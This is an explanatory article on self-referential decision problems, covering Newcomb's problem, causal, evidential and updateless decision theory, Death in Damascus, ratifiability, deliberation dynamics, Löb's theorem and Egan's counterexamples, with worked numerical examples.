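# Instability in self-referential decision procedures: reflective expected utility and recursive prisoner's dilemmas

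## Decisions that depend on predictions of themselves

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent's decision procedure is the rule or program that turns those beliefs and wants into a choice. In most textbook problems, the relevant facts do not change as the agent deliberates. For example, tomorrow's weather does not depend on whether a mountaineer expects to climb. A decision problem is self-referential when a prediction of the choice is one of the facts that determine which choice is best. The prediction may be made by the agent or by somebody studying the agent.

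"Reflective expected utility" is the problem of computing or proving, from inside a decision procedure, how well that procedure will do. Nobody has a finished theory of that name. "Recursive prisoner's dilemma" is also a description rather than a standard model. It covers games in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Each player chooses by predicting the other's decision procedure, which in turn predicts the first player's.

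### An offer to the irrational

The problem can arise with only one agent. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, Gaifman (1999) imagines a Mr. Z. who puts two boxes, each containing $10, in front of a man named Adam. Adam may take the left-hand box or both. Before Adam decides, Z. promises him another $100 if he acts irrationally. Adam believes that Z. is serious and trustworthy and reasons perfectly.

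Without the promise, Adam would take both boxes. With it, the single box looks attractive, since passing up $10 for nothing is irrational and would earn him the $100. But if he gives up $10 to get $100, his choice is rational, and Z. doesn't have to pay. Suppose Adam sees this and goes back to both boxes, which now seem to be the "irrational" choice. If he takes them because he expects the bonus, he is again acting on a good reason, so he forfeits the bonus again. Once he picks either option, the other looks better.

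Gaifman finds the same circle whether Z. has a strict or a loose sense of "rational" in mind. In the strict sense, Adam must believe of every alternative that it would not bring him more, while in the loose sense he must merely not believe of any alternative that it would. Tossing a coin does not help Adam either. The toss is a third option, which he has chosen for a reason, so it earns no bonus, and an even chance of $10 or $20 is worse than a certain $20.

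Gaifman models the puzzle on the liar paradox, the sentence "this sentence is false", which is false if it is true and true if it is false. Some logicians respond that the sentence is neither true nor false. Adam can similarly conclude that no choice of his could meet Z.'s condition, ignore the condition and take the $20. But this makes taking the $20 the only rational choice, so taking the $10 would be irrational after all and would earn him $100.

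Gaifman resolves the puzzle by keeping Z.'s promise out of Adam's deliberation. The promise still has meaning, since a man who took one box on a whim would meet its condition and get the $100, probably to his surprise. But someone who is choosing for reasons cannot use it. Gaifman derives this from a general principle of acyclicity, under which an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the available options but not, in any essential way, to the choosing itself. He exempts choices meant as signals to other people, such as driving to the airport to meet a friend who could easily manage alone, so that she will see the choice. Adam has nobody to signal to. His thought "if I take both boxes for the ordinary reason, I am being rational and lose the bonus" refers to his own choosing, so the principle excludes it, and his remaining reason is that $20 is more than $10.

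Gaifman argues on grounds of coherence that this is a principle and not just an ad hoc fix, and a companion puzzle supports him. Suppose Z. promises the $100 for acting *rationally*. Adam takes both boxes and collects $120 without contradiction, but the promise still gives him no extra reason to do anything. If the second box is stuck and a helper wants $11 to open it, Adam should leave it shut, because paying $11 for $10 would be irrational and would also lose him the bonus.

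In Gaifman's other main example, which is closer to ordinary life, Eve is about to lend $1,000 to an acquaintance. Cassandra, who has an excellent record of forecasting people's behaviour, warns her that he may not repay it, and predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve values full repayment with the promised interest at 13, repayment without interest at 7, losing the money at −16 and not lending at 0. She gives the three outcomes of lending probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1; Cassandra gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If Eve puts a weight of 0.8 on Cassandra's figures and 0.2 on her own, lending is worth about −0.86, so she should refuse. But refusing would falsify Cassandra's prediction that Eve will lend, which would damage Cassandra's record and lower her weight to 0.7. Lending would then be worth about +0.36, so Eve should lend. But lending would confirm the prediction, raise the weight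 above 0.8 and make refusal best again.

Gaifman avoids the circularity by rejecting the use of the second prediction. He argues that Eve cannot use an expert's advice to make a choice and also use that choice to grade the expert, so she should set the prediction aside and refuse the loan.

This seems right for Eve, but the principle is demanding. It forbids a deliberating agent to estimate how likely it is to choose each option, a ban that the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi had already defended. The agent must also separate the facts its choice bears on from the rest, although this division is sometimes what is in dispute, and treat the rest as statistically independent of the choice.

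### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Eve's sums follow the orthodox rule that an agent should prefer the option with the greatest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in several versions. The expected utility of an option A is an average of the values of its possible outcomes, with their probabilities as weights:

EU(A) = Σ P(s if A) × u(A, s)

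Here s runs over the possible states of the world, u(A, s) is the value of doing A in state s, and P(s if A) is the probability of s if the agent does A. The difficulty is in specifying what "if" means in P(s if A).

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, drew attention to decisions that depend on predictions of themselves. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. Three theories differ on what the agent should choose, or why.

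In evidential decision theory, P(s if A) is the ordinary conditional probability of s given that the agent does A. Agents who follow it take only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million.

Causal decision theory evaluates an act only by what it causes, so a fact the agent can't influence keeps the same probability whichever option the agent considers. Its followers take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because the million is already either there or not, and the transparent box adds $1,000 in both cases.

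An agent using updateless decision theory chooses a mapping from every possible observation to an action. It picks the mapping that is best according to the probabilities it held before observing anything, then takes the action the mapping assigns to what it actually observes. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes only the opaque box, because the prediction depends on which mapping the agent has.

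Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. By the evidential calculation, one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while both are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. In the causal calculation, the agent assigns a fixed probability q to the million being in place. One box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and both are worth $1,000 more whatever q is. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers end up richer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports, they reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and some add that a sensible person would cultivate a disposition before the prediction to take one box, even though the act remains a mistake.

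Gaifman favors taking one box. He argues that if repeated trials keep confirming the pattern, Eve can no longer claim that her choice has no bearing on what she finds in the box, even though the contents were already fixed. He therefore stops counting the contents among the independent facts. If he had kept them there, his principle would have required taking two boxes. Newcomb's problem is thus settled by a prior judgment about what depends on what, rather than by acyclicity.

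The updateless approach starts from the agent as a program. The Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* dates its first description to 13 August 2009, when Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has access to its own source code S and to a string X, which encodes all its memories and sensory data, and that must choose an output string Y. In the formal version that McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives, the algorithm first calculates, for every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs,

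EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where E runs over possible courses of events, U(E) is the value of each, and M(f, E) is the weight that E receives if the agent implements f. It stores the best mapping, f\*, and on receiving X it returns f\*(X). The attraction, according to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a page on the Alignment Forum, is that the agent becomes a part of the world it reasons about, whereas causal decision theory treats the decision as though nothing had caused it. The formula leaves open where M is to come from when the agent working it out is itself part of E.

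### The prisoner's dilemma

With two agents, the prediction no longer requires a superhuman predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual story, in which two bank robbers are held in separate cells and each can stay silent or confess. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. The numbers below are utilities, with the row player's first.

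| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting brings a player 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Both players would nevertheless prefer mutual cooperation.

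Now suppose the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. Each faces a version of Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the opaque box. If r is the probability that the twin makes the same choice, the evidential value of cooperating is 3r, and the evidential value of defecting is r + 4(1 − r) = 4 − 3r. Cooperating has the higher value when r exceeds two thirds. On the causal reading, defecting always has the higher value, because neither twin's choice affects the other's.

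Gaifman doubts that similarity alone could raise r, the probability that the players choose alike, above two thirds. Two identical coins tossed in separate rooms will show heads about equally often over many tosses, but each pair of tosses has only a 50% chance of matching. For r to exceed two thirds, the correlation between the players' choices, which is 2r − 1, would have to exceed one third, and that is a lot to infer from similarity. The objection is a good one for human twins, whose choices vary for many reasons they don't share, but it doesn't apply to two copies of one deterministic program that receive the same input, because their outputs cannot differ. Gaifman allows for such cases. He accepts an argument for cooperating if it rests on independent facts that make the two moves match, and not on what each player would conclude from the other's reasons.

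### Fixed points

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares an agent's picture of the world to a map of a territory that includes the map itself. Different maps create different worlds, so the agent can't simply improve the map with more effort, as it could an ordinary approximation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies this point to the standard Bayesian theory of choice, which assumes that the agent already knows every logical truth. This assumption leads to inconsistency when the values of the options depend on what the agent chooses. The same problem can arise when rational agents interact strategically, since each has to think about what the other is choosing.

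A function f lets us compare these cases. If the agent predicts "I will do x", f(x) is the best option given that prediction. A fixed point is an option x for which f(x) = x, so the prediction "I will do x" remains correct after the agent responds to it.

| Problem | From prediction to best choice | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, by dominance | cooperate → defect; defect → defect | defect |
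| Adam and the bonus for irrationality | one box → both; both → one box | none |
| Eve, when Cassandra predicts that she will lend | lend → refuse; refuse → lend | none |
| Eve, when Cassandra predicts that she will refuse | lend → lend; refuse → refuse | both |

The last row adapts a variant by Gaifman in which the prophet Jonah gives advice and adds that his listener will take it. All of Eve's numbers stay the same, but Cassandra now predicts that Eve will refuse the loan. Refusing confirms Cassandra's record and makes her warning more credible, while lending discredits her and makes the loan look sound, so Eve has good reason to make whichever choice she is leaning toward.

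With two players, the map takes the predicted move of each player and replaces it with the best reply to the other player's predicted move. A pair of predictions that the map leaves unchanged is a Nash equilibrium. In the matrix above, the map sends every pair to mutual defection.

A probabilistic prediction may be stable even when no definite one is. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and each option is worth more the less likely a predictor thought it was. If the predicted probability of left is p, left is worth 1 − p and right is worth p. Left is therefore better when p is below one half and right when p is above it. At exactly one half the options are equally good, so the agent may as well randomise evenly, which makes the prediction correct. This solution is fragile, because an indifferent agent has no reason to randomise in exactly that proportion.

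An equilibrium can also violate the terms of the problem it came from. In the ancient crocodile paradox, a crocodile has seized a baby and promises to return it if the parents correctly predict what it will do. IFLScience's *What Logic and Game Theory Says About the Crocodile Paradox* describes an argument by Gerogiorgakis that treats this as a game. At the game's Nash equilibrium, the parents predict that the crocodile will devour the baby, and it does. But then the prediction is correct, so the crocodile has to return the baby. Gerogiorgakis counts the parents' choice as a counterexample to Gaifman's solution, because it obeys Gaifman's principle but is still circular.

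### Four ways the loop can fail

Douglas Hofstadter introduced the term "strange loop" for the wider pattern in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). In a strange loop, moving steadily up or down through the levels of a hierarchy leads back to the start, as on the staircases in M. C. Escher's drawings. In a decision that depends on a prediction of itself, the bottom level is the choice, the next is a prediction of the choice, and the top is the procedure that consults the prediction and outputs the choice, which leads back to the bottom level.

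The loop may have no stable answer, which is Adam's difficulty. Each conclusion he reaches gives him a reason to reverse it, so if he recalculates each time, he will alternate between them. The best-known example in philosophy is Death in Damascus, a 1978 case about a man who has reason to flee whichever city he chooses.

A decision that depends on a prediction of itself may have several answers, including bad ones. Suppose both players in the matrix above follow the rule "cooperate exactly when the other will cooperate". Mutual cooperation, which gives each player 3, satisfies the rule, but so does mutual defection, which gives each player 1. The rule doesn't determine which occurs. If both players expect the other to defect, both will defect and their predictions will be correct.

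The computation may never end. Suppose the same two players are programs, and each predicts the other's choice by running the other's code. The first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on without limit, so neither ever chooses. Stable answers exist here, unlike in Adam's case, but this method never reaches them.

In the last kind of failure, a program cannot prove that its own reasoning is trustworthy. A program could avoid endless simulation by proving general facts about what it and others will do, without running anything. Ideally, it could also prove that its proofs are reliable, meaning that for any statement P, if it can prove P, then P is true. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is an obstacle to this. It applies to any formal theory strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and for reasoning about its own proofs. If such a theory proves □P → P,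 where □P means "P is provable in this theory", then it already proves P.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself. Techniques going back to Kurt Gödel allow the construction of a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then P", or □L → P. Assume that the theory proves □P → P. The argument then runs as follows, with every step inside the theory:

1. If L is provable, then □L → P is provable too, because the two are equivalent.
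2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, because the theory can check its own proofs. In symbols, □L → □□L.
3. Put these together. If L is provable, the theory proves both □L → P and □L, and therefore proves P. So □L → □P.
4. By assumption, □P → P. Hence □L → P.
5. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so the theory has now proved L.
6. Since it has proved L, it can verify that fact, which gives □L. From □L and step 4 it follows that P.

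These steps work for any sentence P. If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P means that the theory never proves a contradiction. The theorem implies that a consistent theory cannot prove this of itself, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. For an agent that acts on proofs, P might be "this action is safe". The agent can prove "if I can prove that this action is safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. It therefore cannot approve its own future conclusions, or those of a copy that reasons by the same rules, just because they will be proved. But the theorem also gives the agent a way to prove P, which is to prove that a proof of P would make P true.

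## From 1978: choices that become worse as the agent settles on them

Death in Damascus takes its name from an old story that Gibbard and Harper (1978) used in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, the paper that also introduced causal decision theory. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo overnight to escape, and Death finds him there the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

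Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death keeps an appointment book, which he fills in weeks ahead using very reliable predictions of where people will be. The man will die if and only if he is in the city that Death has written down. He can't change the entry, but his choice is strong evidence of what it is.

Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let the trip to Aleppo cost 1. Let p be the man's credence, or degree of belief, that he will go to Aleppo. If he thinks Death's predictions are infallible, p is also his credence that Death will be waiting there. By the causal calculation, the two options are worth:

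Aleppo: 10(1 − p) − 1 = 9 − 10p

Damascus: 10p

Aleppo is better when p is below 0.45, and Damascus is better when p is above it. Suppose p starts at 0.2, so Aleppo is worth 7 and Damascus 2. The man decides to go to Aleppo, which raises p to 1. Damascus is now worth 10 and Aleppo −1, so he decides to stay in Damascus. That lowers p to 0, where Aleppo is worth 9 and Damascus 0. If he always switches to the better option, he will alternate forever.

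An evidential decision theorist doesn't have this trouble. Staying means certain death, valued at 0, and going to Aleppo means certain death plus the cost of the trip, or −1, so the theorist stays. *Death in Damascus*, an Alignment Forum entry, describes such an agent as doomed either way and spending its last days where it is more comfortable. A causal theorist objects that this ignores the man's knowledge that one of the two cities is safe.

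### Ratifiability

In 1983 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a test for choices that are evidence about the world. The agent supposes that it has decided on an option, adopts the probabilities it would then have, and uses them to compare all its options. The option it decided on is ratifiable if it still comes out best.

Jeffrey wanted to defend evidential decision theory, and the test makes his theory agree with causal decision theory that an agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An agent that has decided to take one box expects to find the million in it, but given the same probabilities, taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more. An agent that has decided to take both boxes also does best by taking both, so only that choice is ratifiable.

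The man in Damascus has no ratifiable option, so a rule that permits only ratifiable choices rules out both cities. If he has decided on Aleppo, then p = 1 and Damascus is better by 11. If he has decided on Damascus, then p = 0 and Aleppo is better by 9.

He could try to randomise. Suppose he has a device that sends him to Aleppo with a chance of 0.45, and Death can predict that he will use it but not how it will come out. If Death picks the cities with the same chances, each is worth 4.5, so learning that he is committed to the device gives him no reason to switch. *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice* (Harper 2022), a review of the debate by one of its founders, describes an objection that Gibbard raised in 1992. The randomised act is only weakly ratifiable, because every other mixture is then also worth 4.5, including simply going and simply staying. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision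 Instability* (Armendt 2019) mentions a version that rules out the device by having Death hunt down anyone who randomises.

Ratifiability can also pick out a bad option. Harper repeats a case that Anil Gupta suggested to the philosopher Andy Egan, in which Samantha can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. Cigar smokers tend to be people who would do better with cigarettes, and vice versa, but both groups would do worst by not smoking. Non-smokers do best by not smoking, so that is the only ratifiable option of the three. But if Samantha is leaning towards cigars, she has excellent evidence that not smoking would be the worst thing she could do. Harper answers that a suitable mixture of cigars and cigarettes would also be ratifiable, and clearly better, though this answer works only if Samantha can randomise.

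### Deliberating in small steps

The philosopher Brian Skyrms took a different approach in the 1980s, which he developed in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). He treated deliberation as a process that takes time. The agent calculates what each option is worth, becomes somewhat more confident that it will choose the better one, revises its beliefs about the world to match, and calculates again. Skyrms required the process to "seek the good", meaning the agent raises its probability of choosing an option only if it is worth more than the status quo. The status quo is the average value of the options, weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to choose each.

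*Deliberation Dynamics* (2008), an online simulator by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, uses one such rule, known as Nash dynamics:

V = Σ P(A) × U(A)

Cov(A) = U(A) − V if this is positive, and 0 otherwise

P′(A) = (k × P(A) + Cov(A)) / (k + Σ Cov)

Here P(A) is the agent's present probability of choosing A, U(A) is A's expected utility given the agent's present beliefs, V is the value of the status quo, and P′(A) is the new probability. The second sum runs over all the options. A larger constant k makes the probabilities change in smaller steps.

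When the man is again at p = 0.2, the status quo is worth 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 2 = 3, and Aleppo is worth 4 more. With k = 1, his new p is (0.2 + 4)/(1 + 4) = 0.84, far past 0.45. The next step takes him back to about 0.11, and he eventually swings between roughly 0.10 and 0.88. With k = 100, his first step takes him only to 24/104, or about 0.23, and his second to about 0.26. He then climbs towards 0.45 without overshooting. At 0.45 both cities are worth 4.5, so he has no reason to move again.

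Harper's review includes two convergence proofs contributed by Skyrms. Both concern problems with two options, each of which becomes the worse one as the agent grows confident of choosing it. The options are equally good at exactly one probability x\* of choosing the first. One proof assumes that the agent adjusts this probability continuously and smoothly. If y is the probability minus x\*, then y falls whenever it is positive and rises whenever it is negative. The rate of change of y², which is 2y × dy/dt, is therefore negative except at y = 0, so the agent reaches x\* in the limit from any starting point between 0 and 1.

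The other proof covers an agent that moves in separate steps and might jump over x\*. Skyrms gives this agent enough memory to notice when it has crossed x\* and crossed back. Each time this happens, it multiplies the size of its later steps by a fraction such as one half. The agent converges to x\* whether it crosses finitely often and then approaches it from one side, or crosses infinitely often with steps that shrink to zero.

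So whether an agent converges depends on how it adjusts, and the man's beliefs and values give him no reason to adjust slowly. Armendt warns that with three or more options, a given rule may have no stable equilibrium, and learning agents can also fail to converge.

Convergence also leaves the man without a decision. At p = 0.45 he thinks the cities are equally good, but he has to be in one of them tomorrow. Schwarz describes a case in which even reaching this point would be a mistake. Death is right only 60% of the time, but his sister will kill the man if he ends up unsure what he will do. With the values used above, settling on Damascus gives him a 0.4 chance of survival, worth 4, while staying unsure is worth nothing. He should surely settle on a city, but neither city is ratifiable. For example, a man who has settled on Damascus would value Aleppo more, at 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5.

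### The Psychopath Button

Most philosophers treated such cases as curiosities until 2007, when Egan offered several as counterexamples to causal decision theory. In the most famous, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without psychopaths, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would rather live with psychopaths than die.

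Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, sets the value of pressing at 100 if Paul is not a psychopath and −1,000 if he is, and the value of refraining at 0. Paul thinks he has a 90% chance of being a psychopath if he presses and a 5% chance if he refrains. His initial credence that he is a psychopath is 5%, so the causal value of pressing is 0.05 × (−1,000) + 0.95 × 100 = 45, and he should press. But once he has decided to press, his credence rises to 90%, and the value of pressing falls to −890. Egan reports that almost everyone he asked thought pressing was irrational.

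Egan argues that causal decision theorists go wrong by holding fixed their initial views about what would cause what, even though the act will change those views. Judging each act by the views the agent would have on performing it abandons the causal theory altogether. *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* (Fusco 2022) draws on a result that Gibbard and Harper proved in 1978. Their version of causal decision theory weighs outcomes by the probability of statements like "if I pressed, I would die". If Paul presses, this statement is true exactly when he dies, so its probability given that he presses equals the probability that he dies given that he presses. Pressing therefore has a value of −890, as it does in evidential decision theory.

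Causal theorists have mostly replied that Egan's Paul stops thinking too soon. Refraining is also unstable, because once he decides to refrain, he is only 5% likely to be a psychopath, which makes pressing worth 45 again. The two options are equally good when his credence that he is a psychopath is 1/11, which happens when he thinks he is about 4.8% likely to press.

In *No Regrets* (2007; journal version 2008), Arntzenius starts from the maxim that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. He concludes that an ideally rational Paul is at the equilibrium from the outset, and that the story of gradual deliberation only helps us see that such an equilibrium exists. He tentatively adds that making a "mixed decision" is just having these credences about what one will do. But then Paul can no longer use decision theory to decide whether to press, because it evaluates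 only his 4.8% credence that he will press. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (2015), Plommer also argues that in many of these cases the proposal relies on a wrong way of calculating expected utilities, and tentatively prefers a reply by the philosopher James Joyce.

Joyce's 2012 reply uses another of Egan's cases with new numbers, which Harper reproduces. You have a gun aimed at a despot. Shooting and hitting is worth 10, shooting and missing −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people bolder but also makes their hands shake. Of people with the lesion, 80% shoot and always miss. Of those without it, 10% shoot and always hit. At first, shooting has an expected value of 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. But finding that you favour shooting is evidence that you have the lesion, and Joyce holds that you may not act until you have used all the freely available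 evidence. Ignoring it would be like asking for another card at blackjack without looking at the one you hold. You have used all the evidence when your credence in the lesion reaches 0.25, where both options have an expected value of 0 and you may do either.

Joyce accepts that this permits shooting. He distrusts the intuition against shooting because psychologists have documented many systematic errors in how people judge choices. Harper adds that moral qualms about killing may influence people's reactions even when they are told to have none.

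The harder objection is that you'll regret shooting. Two thirds of people who shoot have the lesion, and at that credence shooting is worth about −17. Joyce replies that your decision can't give you a lesion, so at the equilibrium you do not fully trust the belief you will have after shooting. Whether this reply works depends on how you break the tie. If you toss a coin, the result has nothing to do with the lesion, so your credence that you have it should stay at 0.25. But if you just find yourself shooting, as the people in the statistics did, your credence should rise to two thirds, and the regret is well founded.

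Harper, who had long defended ratifiability, looked for a reason to prefer the coin. Joyce had written the value of each act as an average over three possible decisions: to shoot, to refrain and to randomise. Sona Ghosh, who did the computing for Harper's review, solved the resulting three equations for the probabilities of the decisions and found that you must be certain that you will randomise. Harper took this surprising result as grounds for exploring ratifiability further, but it is an artefact of rounding. The randomised act is a mixture of the other two, so its equation is the same mixture of their equations and is redundant. The exact solutions include every probability of randomising from 0 to 1. Ghosh noticed that changing the thirteenth decimal place of one coefficient produced such a range of solutions, but took this as a sign that the software was sensitive to rounding.

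Armendt does not require the agent to reach equilibrium. On his account, causal decision theory ranks the options by the agent's beliefs at each moment, and each ranking is correct for that moment. He thinks Egan errs by taking the initial ranking of Mary, the would-be assassin in Egan's version of the shooting case, and applying it after her beliefs have changed. Once she expects to miss, the causal calculation favours refraining. Armendt agrees with Joyce that an alert agent with time to spare will end at the tie, but deliberation takes time and effort, and it can be rational to stop early. An agent that recognises this kind of problem can skip the deliberation and, in his phrase, "just pick".

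This answers the objection that causal decision theorists must press or shoot regardless. It also makes the right act depend on when the agent must stop deliberating. Paul should press if he has to act at once, but refrain if he has time for one more thought. Armendt accepts this because Paul's beliefs differ at the two moments.

Other writers dispute that Egan has a counterexample. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argues that Egan's cases add nothing to whatever Newcomb's problem already shows against causal decision theory. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, thinks Egan judges the theory by a description of the case inconsistent with the one the theory uses, but grants that a causal theorist can recommend acts that look wrong as soon as the agent decides on them. Bales (2020) argues that the objection fails on certain views of options and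 intentions, and Williamson (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths*, also defends the theory.

### Paying for a coin

In 2014, Ahmed gave a sharper test in which the trip to Aleppo is free and Death is infallible, except that he cannot predict a certain fair coin. For a small fee, the man may let the coin choose his city. At the equilibrium, the man thinks each city is equally likely to be safe, so going to either is worth 5. Letting the coin choose is worth 5 minus the fee, so he should refuse. Ahmed calls this advice absurd, because everyone who refuses dies and half of those who pay survive.

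In a post that borrows the title of Ahmed's paper, *Dicing with death* (2017), Schwarz objects that Ahmed neglects the dynamics of deliberation. The man can't rationally resolve to go to either city, because resolving on one would make the other look better. The only equilibrium seems to be for him to be exactly undecided between the cities and certain that he won't toss the coin. This correctly describes the causal theorist's state of mind, but a man in that state still dies.

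Joyce defends refusing the coin on the grounds that it offers an even chance of survival, which the man already has. But he has that chance only in a peculiar sense, since he is certain that Death will find him wherever he goes. The even chance is his estimate of whether he would survive in each city, averaged over what Death may have written. Harper finds this argument convincing enough to consider giving up ratifiability, but admits that he would still be unwilling to pick a city against a perfect predictor.

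An agent whose choices become worse as it settles on them can lose money. The LessWrong version of the entry *Death in Damascus* adds a $1 ticket that pays $11 if the man survives. A causal agent that doesn't update its beliefs while deciding buys the ticket, then learns which city it has chosen, realises that the ticket is worthless and sells it back for a cent. Deliberating to equilibrium does not prevent this, because the agent settles on an even mixture of "Damascus with ticket" and "Aleppo with ticket", and a 50% chance of $11 seems well worth $1.

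Timing changes the causal theorist's answer. In a variant by Joyce, the man may pay for the coin before he faces the choice of city, and Death has predicted whether he will pay. If Death predicted that the man would pay, Death chose a city at random; otherwise, Death followed his usual practice. Joyce agrees that the man should pay in this case. He will choose a city later, so that choice is not among his present options, and he may treat it like any other event he can predict.

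### What a stable theory has to give up

Some philosophers want to replace causal decision theory with a theory whose advice does not change as the agent makes up its mind. In *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, Gallow shares their discomfort with unstable advice, and he thinks a permission that lapses whenever someone uses it is not a genuine permission. But he proves that any plausible stable theory must violate a causal version of the Sure Thing Principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage made a foundation of expected utility theory.

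Suppose somebody bets you that the world will end tonight. If it does, nobody will be paid, so you may as well ignore that possibility and ask whether you would want the bet if the world survives. In general, let E be something your choice doesn't affect. If options A and B are equally rational supposing E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall exactly when A is at least as rational as B supposing E is true.

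Gallow calls a theory stable if it ranks all the options using only two tables, one giving the value of each option in each state of the world and the other giving the probability of each state given each choice. The agent's probability of making each choice is not an input, so changing it cannot alter the ranking. Evidential decision theory is stable. Gallow also makes two assumptions. The first is that an option is irrational if all its outcomes are worse than some value and all the outcomes of every other option are better than that value. The second is that an agent with no special attitude to risk treats an expected amount like a known one.

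The assumption about risk has a useful consequence. The ranking can depend only on what each option is worth on the supposition of each choice. For the man in Damascus, with the trip to Aleppo costing 1 again, these values are:

| | If he chooses Aleppo | If he chooses Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| **Value of Aleppo** | −1 | 9 |
| **Value of Damascus** | 10 | 0 |

Gallow next shows that the scale of each column makes no difference. The argument adds a state that can arise only if the man chooses Aleppo, and in which every option is worth the same amount b. By the Sure Thing Principle, he may ignore this state. But if it has probability 1 − a when he chooses Aleppo, adding it changes every entry x in the first column to ax + (1 − a)b. By repeating and reversing such changes, one can multiply any column by a positive number, or add any constant to it, without affecting the ranking. Adding 1 to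 the first column and dividing it by 11, then dividing the second column by 9, gives a table in which Aleppo is worth 0 and 1, and Damascus 1 and 0. The two cities are now interchangeable, so a stable theory must rank them equally. The cost of the trip no longer affects the table, and the same would be true of any cost below 10.

A contradiction follows from adding a state to the interchangeable table, whose options we can call A and B. The state has a probability of 0.2 whichever option the agent chooses, and in it A is worth 1 and B is worth 0. A is therefore better if the state obtains. If it doesn't obtain, A and B are equally good by symmetry, so the Sure Thing Principle makes A better overall. When the values are combined, A is worth 0.2 and B is worth 0.8 if the agent chooses A, while A is worth 1 and B is worth 0 if it chooses B. Subtracting 0.2 from each value in the first pair and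 dividing the results by 0.6 gives the interchangeable table again, in which A and B are equally good, and this contradicts the conclusion that A is better.

Gallow proves a similar result for a weaker principle, which lets the agent ignore a state only when A and B have the same outcome in it. The example has three options, A, B and C, each of which yields 1 in its own state and 0 in the others. The probabilities are as follows:

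| | If A is chosen | If B is chosen | If C is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| **State B** | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |
| **State C** | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |

The options are symmetric, so all three are equally good. A and B both pay 0 in state C, so they must still be equally good supposing that state C does not obtain. Under that supposition C is worth nothing, and Gallow assumes that the agent may remove such an option from the menu. But A is now worth 2/5 if the agent chooses A and 1/3 if it chooses B, while B is worth 3/5 and 2/3 respectively. B is always worth more than one half and A always less, so B must be better.

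These results imply that a reply to Egan cannot both be stable and satisfy the Sure Thing Principle. Gallow classes Arntzenius's theory as stable, so it violates the principle. The theories of Skyrms and Joyce are not stable, because their advice can depend on the agent's initial credences, but he says they violate the principle too. Armendt's version satisfies the principle but remains unstable. Evidential theorists can accept the result with little regret, since the proof requires the agent to ignore states that are more likely on one choice than on another, and they already treat such differences as reasons. Causal theorists who want stability have to give up the principle, which they also wanted to keep.

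### Playing safe

Solomon suggests that some of the trouble comes from people's aversion to risk. His main example is a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, in which an agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has put $100 in whichever box it expected the agent not to take, or $50 in each if it expected the agent to take the envelope. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. A causal theorist will therefore never take the envelope, though most people who choose a box will find it empty.

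Solomon applies a theory by Lara Buchak in which agents give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. An agent that squares its probabilities, for instance, treats a 50% chance of an improvement as if it were 25%. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor is 50% likely to have expected the envelope and 25% likely to have expected each box. A box then has a 75% chance of containing at least $50 and a 25% chance of containing $100, so its risk-weighted value is 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = $31.25, which is less than the envelope's. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, deliberation settles where the agent is about 85% likely to take the envelope, even though it is indifferent between all three options at that point.

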